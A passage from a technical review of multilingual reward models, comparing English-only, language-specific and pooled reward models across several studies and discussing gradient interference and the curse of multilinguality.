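Hong and colleagues explain the English lead by arguing that English preference training does the least damage to what the base model knows about other languages. To measure the damage, they took passages that exist in parallel translations in all five languages. For each passage, they collected the model's final internal vector in each language and stacked the five vectors into a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which describe how much the vectors extend in each of five independent directions, and took the share of the largest:

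$$f=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}$$

$f$ would be 1 if all five vectors were identical, and 0.2 if they were equally long and at right angles to one another. A rise in $f$ during training therefore means that the model distinguishes the languages less well, which Hong and colleagues call representation collapse. The English reward models stayed closest to the base model, and the Korean ones moved furthest towards collapse. The effect was stronger in Llama, where the target-language reward models also did worse.

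This is a correlation across a handful of models, and poor training data could cause both the collapse and the low accuracy. It also isn't obvious that keeping languages apart should help. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) did nearly the opposite. They trained a reward model on English preferences and used unlabeled target-language text to train it to make the two languages indistinguishable in its internal vectors. Average accuracy in Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 62% to 66%. The two results may be compatible, since this method keeps better and worse answers apart while it merges the languages, but a higher $f$ can't be bad in itself.

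### From scores to policies

Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to label answers for DPO, training a separate policy in each target language. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 translated prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, and averaged the results over five runs. Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate by up to 9.3 points, in Spanish. They produced better policies than labels from the target-language reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean. The two tied in Chinese, even though the English reward model was 3 to 5 points more accurate there overall. This may be because the English reward model was weak on ordinary chat, and the test prompts are mostly everyday requests rather than mathematics or code.

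### Was it the language or the translation?

This experiment trained the target-language reward models on machine translations and the English ones on the original text. The comparison therefore varies both the language of the preferences and whether they were machine-translated. Bad translations would harm a Korean reward model even if Korean preferences are just as useful as English ones. Code and mathematics, where the English models had their largest lead, are also easy to damage in translation.

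The results for Chinese fit this explanation. With Llama, the Chinese reward model was the least accurate of the five on the Chinese test, behind even the Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Poor translation of the training data into Chinese seems a more likely cause than training on Chinese preferences in itself. The test was also translated, so the ability to recognize natural Chinese could not improve a model's score.

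Results are mixed when preferences are collected in the target language rather than translated. Wen and colleagues got a more accurate Chinese reward model from native labels than from any English dataset, though the test came from the same project as the labels. Wu and colleagues also used native ratings, but their English reward model still produced better summaries under best-of-n. So translation can't fully explain the success of English reward models.

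Reward models trained on translated data sometimes outperform an English one. Wu and Choudhury translated preference pairs from three Reddit forums into Korean, Thai and Chinese, for both training and testing. Reward models trained on the translations were more accurate than the English one in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the ninth, averaging 66% against 62%. Their base model was Gemma-2b, which Google trained mostly on English text, so the English reward model had less knowledge of other languages. This fits Hong and colleagues' view that transfer depends on a multilingual base model, though they did not test this by training reward models on an English-centered one.

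*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a related experiment with language models that judge answers in words instead of returning a score. The judges were trained separately in English, Spanish and Basque. Judges trained in the test language did best, but those trained in another language still did better than untrained ones. Basque has far fewer speakers and much less text than any language in the two 2024 studies.

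Neither of those studies included a low-resource language. Wu and colleagues list this among their limitations, and the failures *Relic* found in languages such as Bodo suggest that their results may not hold for low-resource languages.

### Scoring the answer against an English prompt

An English reward model can score a German prompt and answer directly, or the developer can translate one or both into English first. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three such methods without training a separate reward model.

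They relied on the fact that DPO leaves a reward model behind in the policy. If English DPO made an answer more likely than it was before, the answer probably resembles what people preferred in the training data. The ratio of the two probabilities can therefore serve as a score. For an answer $y$ in another language, they used

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

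where $\pi$ is the model after English DPO and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the model before it. The prompt $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the English version of the user's prompt, with an added request to answer in the target language. The answer itself stays in that language. The last term subtracts points for length, and Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each language so that the preferred answers would not be systematically longer than the rejected ones.

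The starting policy was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with English preference training. It wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in every language. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair for another round of DPO.

The table compares this reward with two alternatives, with results averaged over Spanish, Russian, German and French. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer matches GPT-4o's choice, measured on a sample of 100 pairs per language. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and are statistically corrected for answer length.

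| Reward | Prompt | Answer | Accuracy | Win rate after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 11.0% |
| Direct | Target language | Target language | 56% | 12.5% |
| Translate to English | English | Translated into English | 47% | 7.3% |
| Implicit cross-lingual | English | Target language | 65% | 15.5% |

Changing only the language of the prompt made a clear difference. The direct reward, the plain English-only arrangement, improved French by 4 points but did not improve German. With English prompts, all four languages gained 3 to 6 points. A conventional reward model trained on multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena reached 62% accuracy, but the samples are too small to distinguish this from 65%.

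Translating the answers was worse than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues suspect that the translations, which the eight-billion-parameter model produced itself, distorted the answers. The score also depends on the exact probability of each word, so it may be unusually sensitive to clumsy wording. A conventional English reward model with a good translation system might do much better.

Yang and colleagues also ran two rounds of training with Bengali, Swahili and Thai:

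| Language | Win rate, before and after | Corrected for length, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.4% → 14.1% | 3.0% → 7.9% |
| Swahili | 3.4% → 6.3% | 2.6% → 3.2% |
| Thai | 14.2% → 29.6% | 10.3% → 23.2% |

Thai and Bengali improved a good deal on both measures. Swahili's win rate nearly doubled, but only 0.6 points of the gain remained after correcting for length, so most of it may come from longer answers. The same model writes and scores the answers, and a model that writes poor Swahili is unlikely to judge it well. Yang and colleagues did not compare this method with the other rewards in these three languages, or with a reward model trained on Swahili preferences.

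## Training one reward model on many languages

A multilingual reward model can learn from whatever native labels each language has. It beats a language-specific or English-only reward model when positive transfer between languages outweighs interference.

### How pooling works

The training procedure is almost the same as for a single language. The developer shuffles the preference pairs from all languages together and trains one base model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model needs no language label because the language is obvious from the text.

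The main decision is how often to draw from each language. A common approach in multilingual training is to give a language with $n$ examples a probability proportional to $n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the developer with 40,000 English, 10,000 German, 3,000 Turkish and 300 Swahili pairs, 53,300 draws would work out like this:

| $\alpha$ | English | German | Turkish | Swahili | Times the model sees each Swahili pair |
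|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 27% | 15% | 5% | 8 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 44 |

Sampling each language in proportion to its data gives Swahili almost no influence on the weights, but if every language gets an equal share, the model will probably memorize the 300 Swahili preference pairs long before training ends.

Pooling languages does not remove the constant offsets between their rewards that the Bradley-Terry loss allows. Preference pairs with answers in different languages would limit these offsets, but most datasets have few such pairs.

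### A three-way comparison on mathematics

The most direct test of the three arrangements used mathematics problems. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language-specific, English-only and multilingual versions of a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

Every step in the training data has a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. The model estimates the probability $r_i$ that step $i$ is correct. For a solution with $K$ steps, the loss is

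$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong. The score for a whole solution is the average over its steps. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss penalizes a constant offset, because a score of 0.9 is supposed to mean a 90% chance of being correct, whatever the language.

Wang and colleagues combined two English datasets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, for a total of about 850,000 examples. They machine-translated the data into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese, and trained every reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. In the tests, three other models generated 64 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the best one. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems per language.

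The table gives the share of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over the seven training languages.

| Test and model writing the solutions | Language-specific | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral | 42.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 | 43.3% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| MATH500, DeepSeekMath | 55.1% | 54.9% | 55.6% |
| MGSM, MetaMath-Mistral | 76.0% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
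| MGSM, Llama 3.1 | 81.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| MGSM, DeepSeekMath | 80.5% | 79.0% | 80.5% |

The multilingual reward model scores highest or ties for highest in every row, but its lead is usually very small. On MATH500 it leads the language-specific models by at most 1.5 points and the English-only model by at most 1.2. Using any of these reward models makes a much bigger difference than choosing between them. Without one, Llama's first answer to a MATH500 problem was right only 24% of the time in these languages, and a majority vote among its 64 solutions was right 33% of the time.

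With 500 problems, one language's score has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparisons between reward models are more precise, because all of them choose among solutions to the same problems. Averaging over seven languages helps only a little more, because the problems are translations of one another and the results are therefore not independent. The English scores give a hint of the noise: the English-only model and the language-specific model for English should be the same model, yet the paper lists them at 62.4% and 63.0% with DeepSeekMath.

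Across both tests and all three solution writers, the multilingual model beat the language-specific model in 27 of 42 comparisons, tied in two and lost in 13. Wang and colleagues write that the multilingual model wins consistently, but that is not true in individual languages. For English, it scored about 1 to 2 points higher on MATH500 and about 1 to 2 points lower on MGSM.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from more data. The paper's description of this comparison does not specify whether the multilingual model trained on the same number of examples as the other models or on all seven translated sets, which would be almost six million examples. The extra examples would be translations of the same solutions, but even translations add some variety.

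### Swahili and languages outside the training data

Swahili is the only lower-resource language among the seven, and its results differ from the averages:

| Swahili results | Language-specific | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 | 26.2% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| MATH500, DeepSeekMath | 29.2% | 29.4% | 30.6% |
| MGSM, MetaMath-Mistral | 36.0% | 27.2% | 33.2% |
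| MGSM, Llama 3.1 | 62.4% | 50.4% | 59.6% |
| MGSM, DeepSeekMath | 32.0% | 18.4% | 30.0% |

On MGSM, the English-only model scored 6 to 14 points lower than the other two. The Swahili-only model beat the multilingual one with all three solution writers, but only by five to seven problems out of 250. So Swahili training data clearly helped on MGSM, the easier test, and pooling it with six other languages may have hurt slightly. On MATH500, all three reward models did about equally badly, perhaps because the solution writers produced few correct Swahili solutions to choose from.

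Swahili also accounts for most of the multilingual model's lead over the English-only one on MGSM. Without Swahili, the English-only model scores slightly higher with MetaMath-Mistral (84.9% to 84.4%) and DeepSeekMath (89.1% to 88.9%), and lower only with Llama (84.1% to 85.7%).

This Swahili reward model had as many training examples as the English one because its data was translated from the same set. A reward model trained on data originally written in Swahili would usually have far fewer. Mathematics also suits translation, since translating a solution doesn't change which steps are correct. Preferences about tone or politeness may not carry over so easily.

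Wang and colleagues also tested Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai, which were not in the training data. On MATH500, the multilingual reward model averaged 33.3%, 36.4% and 43.7% across the three models that wrote the solutions, against 32.9%, 36.3% and 41.9% for the English-only reward model. (The paper prints 39.4% and 39.1% for MetaMath-Mistral, but these do not match its own results for the four languages, so the figures here are recomputed.) On MGSM, the multilingual reward model was 3.7 points ahead with Llama, 1.4 ahead with DeepSeekMath and level with MetaMath-Mistral. Training on several languages may help a reward model generalize to new ones, but the evidence depends heavily on which model writes the solutions.

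### How many languages and how much English

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues held the total number of training examples fixed and divided it equally among one to seven languages. The solutions came from Llama, and the test was MGSM in all 11 languages. Average accuracy rose up to about five training languages and then stopped improving. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because each language's share of the data had become too small.

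Extra data cannot explain the rise up to five languages, which partly answers the question about the main comparison. But the reward models trained on one language were mostly tested on languages they had never trained on. The experiment is good evidence that training on a mixture works better across 11 languages than training on just one. It doesn't show that the mixture beats a separate reward model in each language.

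They also varied the share of English, dividing the rest equally among the other six languages. Raising the English share from 0% to 1% improved results, especially in the four languages outside the training data. Most of the gains came below 50%, and results declined slightly above that. A reward model trained on 70% English still did better than one trained only on English. If the same held for preference data, which nobody has shown, the developer with four languages should sample English less often than its natural share of 75%.

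The multilingual model's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from rose from 2 to 64. It also beat the English-only model when both were trained with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. Both models did better with full training.

Another analysis took Russian solutions on which all three reward models had failed and recorded the first step each model misjudged. The multilingual model made fewer of its first mistakes in the first five steps and slightly more in later ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that errors propagate less. This is only weak evidence for the multilingual model, because the analysis excludes every problem that any of the reward models got right.

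These results all come from best-of-n. The paper's one reinforcement learning experiment used PPO to train Llama on scores from the multilingual process reward model, which raised average accuracy on MGSM from 56.2% to 58.0%. Swahili improved from 33.6% to 41.2%, but Bengali fell from 45.2% to 40.4%. With a multilingual reward model that scored only whole solutions, average accuracy was 55.9%. The experiment didn't include a language-specific or English-only reward model, so we don't know whether the small differences under best-of-n would also appear with reinforcement learning.

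### Comparing answers written in different languages

A shared reward model can also rank a Spanish solution against a Japanese one, which separately trained Bradley-Terry models cannot do directly because their scores are on different scales.

In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on about 88,000 correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school problems in eight languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The reward model estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct. At test time, a language model solves the same MGSM problem once in each language, and the reward model picks the solution it scores highest.

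The table compares this with ranking eight solutions in a single language, using the same reward model throughout. The majority vote uses one solution per language and no reward model.

| Model writing the solutions | Eight in one language, average | Eight in English | One per language, majority vote | One per language, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.3% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 83.2% |
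| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 90.0% | 73.4% | 84.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 76.4% | 91.2% | 78.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 92.8% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Phi-3 7B | 79.5% | 94.0% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.2% |

Ranking across languages beat the single-language average by 7 to 13 points. Much of this gain must come from giving every problem an English attempt, since English is the strongest language for all six models. Writing all eight solutions in English did even better in every case. Mixing languages beat English only when there were fewer solutions to choose from.

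The comparison with majority voting is more informative about the reward model, which beat voting by 3.5 to 10.6 points on the same kind of mixed pool. This suggests that its scores are at least roughly comparable across languages, although a reward model that simply favored English solutions would also do well. Rajaee and colleagues found that some pools without English did better than some pools with it, so the reward model was probably not relying on English alone.

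Rajaee and colleagues left out separate reward models because Wang and colleagues had reported that these always do worse. The Swahili results on MGSM contradict that, and Rajaee and colleagues excluded Swahili and two other languages because language models do poorly in them. Scores from separate models trained with this loss might even be comparable across languages, since each model outputs a probability. But every model's probabilities would have to be accurate, which is hard to ensure with little data.

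The method is also easier to use in mathematics than in conversation, because a Thai user can take a numerical answer from a solution written in German but would need a letter to be written in Thai.

### Adding German ratings to English ones

The simplest pooling experiment outside mathematics is in an appendix to the summarization study by Wu and colleagues. They trained one reward model on the human ratings for English and German, the two best source languages under best-of-n. They expected a bilingual model to learn a notion of quality that depends less on the language.

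| Policy's language | German reward model | English reward model | English and German together |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| English | 50.8% | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| Spanish | 63.0% | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| Russian | 66.7% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Turkish | 63.0% | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| Vietnamese | 60.4% | 63.1% | 64.1% |

These are win rates against the policy without best-of-n, with PaLM-2-L as judge. The bilingual reward model stayed within a point of the English one in every comparison. For German policies, the bilingual model's win rate was 4.3 points higher than the German reward model's, and the English model's was 4.1 points higher. Adding 8,400 German ratings to 14,000 English ones made almost no difference, even in German.

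Including the weaker language also did not hurt the pooled model's performance. Wu and colleagues point out that if a pooled model reliably matches one trained only on its best source language, a developer doesn't have to work out which language that is. They tested only one pair of languages, both Germanic, and only with best-of-n.

### Human preferences in 13 languages

In the largest comparison using human preferences, pooling languages made the reward model worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Nvidia built from 40,476 human comparisons. Of these, 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English and were judged by people fluent in the language. Chinese makes up 30% of the non-English comparisons, Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each, and Indonesian, the smallest, 2%. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, so the non-English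 pairs are not translations from English.

Annotators were instructed to take two points off a five-point clarity score when the reply to a Chinese prompt was in English, and four points when it was in Japanese. Pairs of replies in different languages train a reward model to penalize answers in the wrong language, which pairs in a single language cannot do.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the English comparisons, the non-English comparisons, or both. They tested the models on two English benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in RM-Bench's easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs.

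| Training data | RM-Bench | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (32,413 comparisons) | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| 13 other languages (8,063) | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| All | 78.5% | 89.4% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

The reward model trained without any English comparisons was more accurate on RM-Bench, which is in English, than the one trained on four times as many comparisons, all in English. The difference probably comes mostly from answer length rather than language. The preferred answer was on average 9% to 19% longer in the English data, depending on the subset, but only 4% longer in the other languages. The English reward model therefore learned a stronger preference for longer answers. It chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 85% of the time, but over a long wrong one only 60% of the time. The corresponding figures for the multilingual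 model were 85% and 78%.

The pooled model was less accurate overall than either of the others on both benchmarks, although on JudgeBench it trailed the multilingual model by only half a point. This looks like negative interference, but the two parts of the dataset differ in more than language. Different companies recruited the annotators, the prompts came from different collections, and the annotators of the non-English data gave weaker preferences more often. Pooling two English datasets that differed in these ways might have lowered accuracy just as much.

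The problem disappeared when Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The generative model trained on all the data scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.4% for the English version and 72.3% for the multilingual one. On RM-Bench it scored 82.7%, about the same as the English version and 1.5 points below the multilingual one. The researchers suggest that writing a critique helps the model adapt to the different parts of the data, but it also takes more than 100 times as much computation per judgment.

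They then used the conventional English and multilingual reward models to train policies. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts in which a language model judges the answers, the starting policy scored 62.4. Training with the English reward model raised the score to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8, even though the multilingual model was more accurate on RM-Bench. But the policy trained with the English reward model wrote answers more than three times as long as the starting policy's, and automatic judges tend to favor long answers.

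Each policy was trained on the prompts from its reward model's data, so the English reward model scored answers to English prompts and the multilingual one scored answers to prompts in other languages. Because the reward model's language and the policy's language changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It included no policy trained with the pooled reward model and no tests outside English.

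### A judge for 72 languages

*mR3* later tested Nvidia's generative reward models in other languages, as baselines for its own models, which also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The mR3 training data covers 72 languages, the most of any reward model at the time.

The developers started with more than three million examples from six public datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer3-Preference, and collections on safety, general knowledge, mathematics and code. An open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each example in three ways:

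- with instructions and reasoning in English
- with instructions in the example's own language and reasoning in English
- with both in the example's own language

The developers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They then discarded examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, got right in all five attempts. This left 441,000 examples, from which they selected 100,000, favoring the harder ones. About half are safety judgments.

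The dataset has very little data for many of its languages. About 95,000 of the examples are in 26 well-resourced languages, while 22 of the other languages, including Klingon, have 34 examples between them. The selection method also works against low-resource languages, because it removes every example that GPT-OSS-120B could not judge correctly in the language itself.

The table compares mR3 with its Qwen3 base models and with R3, an earlier family of judges trained on English data. All of them reasoned in English. Each column gives accuracy on preference pairs.

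| Model | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | RewardBench (English) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.5% | 88.0% | 80.1% | 68.8% |
| R3 4B | 84.6% | 87.5% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| mR3 4B | 87.6% | 89.7% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.5% | 89.7% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3 14B | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3 14B | 89.2% | 90.8% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Nvidia 49B, English | 88.3% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 69.6% |
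| Nvidia 49B, multilingual | 89.0% | 89.6% | 76.3% | 68.4% |

The mR3 models beat R3 on every multilingual benchmark at both sizes, and the 14B model nearly matched R3 in English. The developers attribute this to the multilingual training data. They may be right, but mR3 was also trained on far more data, with 100,000 examples against 14,000 for the smaller R3 model and 4,000 for the larger. The gains over the base model also shrink with size, from 2–3 points at 4B to about 1 point at 14B, and Qwen3 14B was already a good multilingual judge before this training.

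Nvidia's two models share a base model, so they make a closer comparison. The multilingual one scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on three benchmarks, including the English one, and 1.2 points lower in Indonesian. HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 170 Indonesian comparisons, which may be too few to help. The multilingual model's training data is somewhat uncertain. *mR3* lists 40,500 examples for it, which would make it the pooled model, but Nvidia's own multilingual reward model used only the 8,063 non-English comparisons.

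The mR3 paper also tested whether a judge should reason in the language it is judging. English instructions and reasoning remained the most accurate combination after training, but reasoning in the language being judged improved the most and became more accurate than the base model's reasoning in English. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the trained model's reasoning in their own language at 2.8 out of 3 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.1 for the base model.

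Finally, the developers used mR3 14B and Nvidia's multilingual model to label pairs for DPO, starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. On open-ended prompts in 23 languages, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3's labels and to 47.0% with Nvidia's. Nvidia's model produced the better policy on this test even though it was the less accurate judge on all four benchmarks. The policy trained with mR3's labels did better on regional knowledge (68.8% against 66.1%) and on mathematics. The experiment did not include a language-specific or English-only reward model for comparison.

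## When languages help and when they interfere

Training on several languages together helped some reward models and hurt others, partly because training on one language changes weights that the other languages also use.

### Several gradients on the same weights

Each training step starts from a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss would change with each weight. The step then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a shared reward model, each language's preference pairs produce their own gradient on the same weights. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, give a first-order approximation of what a small step on language $i$ does to the loss in language $j$:

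$$\Delta L_j\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_j\cdot\nabla L_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the dot product multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and sums the products. If the dot product is positive, training on one language also lowers the loss in the other (positive transfer), but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the other language's loss rises (negative interference).

Suppose a reward model had only two weights, one for how much it rewards accuracy and one for how much it rewards length. The English loss falls fastest if the weights change in the direction (2, 1), the German loss in the direction (1, 2), and the Swahili loss in the direction (1, −3), because the Swahili annotators liked short answers. (These are the gradients with their signs reversed, which leaves the dot products the same.) With a step size of 0.1, a step on English pairs has these effects:

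| Language | Dot product with English | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 | −0.4 |
| Swahili | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1 | +0.1 |

In practice, a batch usually contains several languages, and each training step follows the average of their directions. With half English and half Swahili, the average direction is (1.5, −1). The Swahili loss then falls by 0.45, and the English loss falls by 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would fall after a step on English alone. So a conflict can slow learning without raising the loss for either language. In this example, the Swahili loss rises only if English makes up more than about 91% of the batch. But a developer who has 40,000 English pairs and 300 Swahili pairs and samples them in proportion will exceed that threshold, with batches that are 99% English.

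A real reward model has billions of weights and can detect the language of the text it scores. A large enough network can learn to reward length in English and brevity in Swahili, so disagreement between annotators in different languages doesn't have to cause lasting interference.

### Three explanations for the same bad result

If a language does worse in a shared model than in its own, conflicting gradients are only one possible reason.

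| Cause | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | Steps that help one language undo progress in another | Measure the dot products, or change how training combines the gradients |
| Limited capacity | The network is too small to fit every language well | Train a larger network on the same data |
| Fewer examples per language | Under a fixed budget, a new language displaces examples of the others | Add the new language without removing anything |

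The causes overlap because a small network has to share more of its weights across languages, which makes conflicts more likely. Many experiments also change all three causes at once. For example, the process reward models that stopped improving beyond about five training languages had a fixed total number of examples. Adding languages left fewer examples for each one, so conflict between languages may not have caused the plateau.

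Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, separated capacity from data in a study of 774 training runs, with language models of up to eight billion parameters. They fitted the loss in each language to

$$L=L_\infty+A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of text per language. The other symbols are fitted constants. They found $\phi=0.11$, which means that more languages require more capacity, and $\psi=-0.04$, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are others. To cover four times as many languages with no loss in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language. Positive transfer and a shortage of capacity can therefore occur in the same model.

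### Interference in low-resource languages

*On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020), the first systematic study of the problem, found that interference between languages can reduce performance in low-resource languages as well as high-resource ones. Researchers had previously reported it mostly in high-resource languages, while low-resource ones seemed to benefit from sharing a model.

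For each of six languages, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov pretrained one model on that language alone and another on that language plus English. They then fine-tuned and tested both models in that language. Arabic, French and Russian had between 9 and 16 million sentences of Wikipedia text, while Hindi, Swahili and Telugu had half a million or fewer. The table gives each model's F1 score out of 100, with the single-language model first.

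| Language | Finding names | Tagging parts of speech | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.2 → 86.9 | 92.7 → 89.2 | 74.2 → 71.3 |
| French | 88.0 → 86.5 | 76.2 → 75.8 | – |
| Russian | 87.8 → 84.2 | 96.7 → 93.2 | 63.1 → 58.2 |
| Hindi | 89.1 → 88.3 | 97.0 → 95.2 | – |
| Telugu | 82.1 → 76.2 | 94.5 → 88.7 | 58.2 → 52.2 |
| Swahili | 85.1 → 86.1 | – | 52.5 → 52.8 |

Telugu lost about six points on every task, more than any high-resource language. Only Swahili gained from English, and not by much.

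The researchers examined four factors that might explain this: the amount of text, the similarity of the languages, gradient conflict, and how many weights the languages really share.

The amount of text mattered, but mainly because small datasets lead to overfitting. When French and Russian were each cut to 100,000 sentences, models trained on either language together with English did better than models trained on that language alone. English scored about the same whether it was paired with all of the other language's text or only 100,000 sentences.

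Results were mixed on whether similar languages help each other. English did worse when trained with Russian than with French, which is closer to English. But adding Marathi to the Hindi-English model did not help Hindi, and adding Kannada to the Telugu-English model did not help Telugu, although Marathi is related to Hindi and Kannada to Telugu.

Gradient conflict was measured by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths and runs from −1 to 1. Gradients from Arabic and English text were less similar than gradients from two batches of English text, and the similarity between Arabic and English gradients was negative early in training. French and English showed the same pattern more weakly.

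Finally, they pruned each bilingual model separately for its two languages to see which weights each language needed. Many weights mattered for both, but some mattered for only one, especially in the upper layers.

Giving each language its own feedforward layers (one of the two main parts of each network layer) removed most of the interference. The average score for finding names rose from 84.7 to 86.5, compared with 86.9 for models trained on one language. But the change also removed nearly all the transfer between languages. When the researchers fine-tuned such a model on English and tested it in the other language, the average score fell from 57.4 to 13.8.

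The study doesn't establish which cause was responsible. Its models were tiny by current standards, with roughly 40 million parameters judging by their layer sizes. The bilingual models were no larger than the others and trained for the same number of steps, so each language had less capacity and fewer training steps, on top of having conflicting gradients. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that enlarging translation models to standard sizes consistently reduced interference, which suggests that limited capacity was a large part of the cause.

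### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for a pattern they saw in models of a fixed size. Adding languages improves results at first, especially for low-resource languages, but beyond some point results get worse. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* that the number of languages is not really the problem.

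In one study, researchers trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages and raised the share of English in two ways. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens (word pieces), the loss in the other languages stayed steady until English reached about 40%, then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English on top, the loss did not get worse even at 60% English. So the damage in the first case came from having less text in the other languages.

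In another experiment, Foroutan and colleagues kept English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language's share followed the amount of text available, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. When small languages got more than their natural share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. They attribute this to the models' finite capacity and the low quality of the text in small languages, which oversampling amplifies.

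The first of these results is less surprising than it sounds, because the languages added last have so little text that they hardly change a mixture in natural proportions. When Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, they found a penalty for adding languages, though it was smaller in larger models. Foroutan and colleagues did not test text quality separately from the amount of oversampling. Still, their explanation is a useful warning for preference training, since a developer who oversamples Swahili also repeats any wrong labels among its pairs.

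*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's internal space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to represent them all well. The proof shows that a good arrangement of the languages exists, but not that training will produce it.

Pretraining evidence is mixed on whether training one reward model per language family might reduce interference. Longpre and colleagues found better transfer between languages that share a family, but sharing a script made a bigger difference, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. In the experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, Slavic languages did about as well with English as the dominant training language as with Russian, as long as the dominant language made up no more than half of the data. Using both English and Russian worked best.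 *Interference Matrix* (2025) measures interference between pairs of languages, and models trained on groups with low measured interference did better. A Turkic reward model would probably benefit from English preference pairs too, so dividing languages strictly by family could exclude useful data.

### Starting from a multilingual base model

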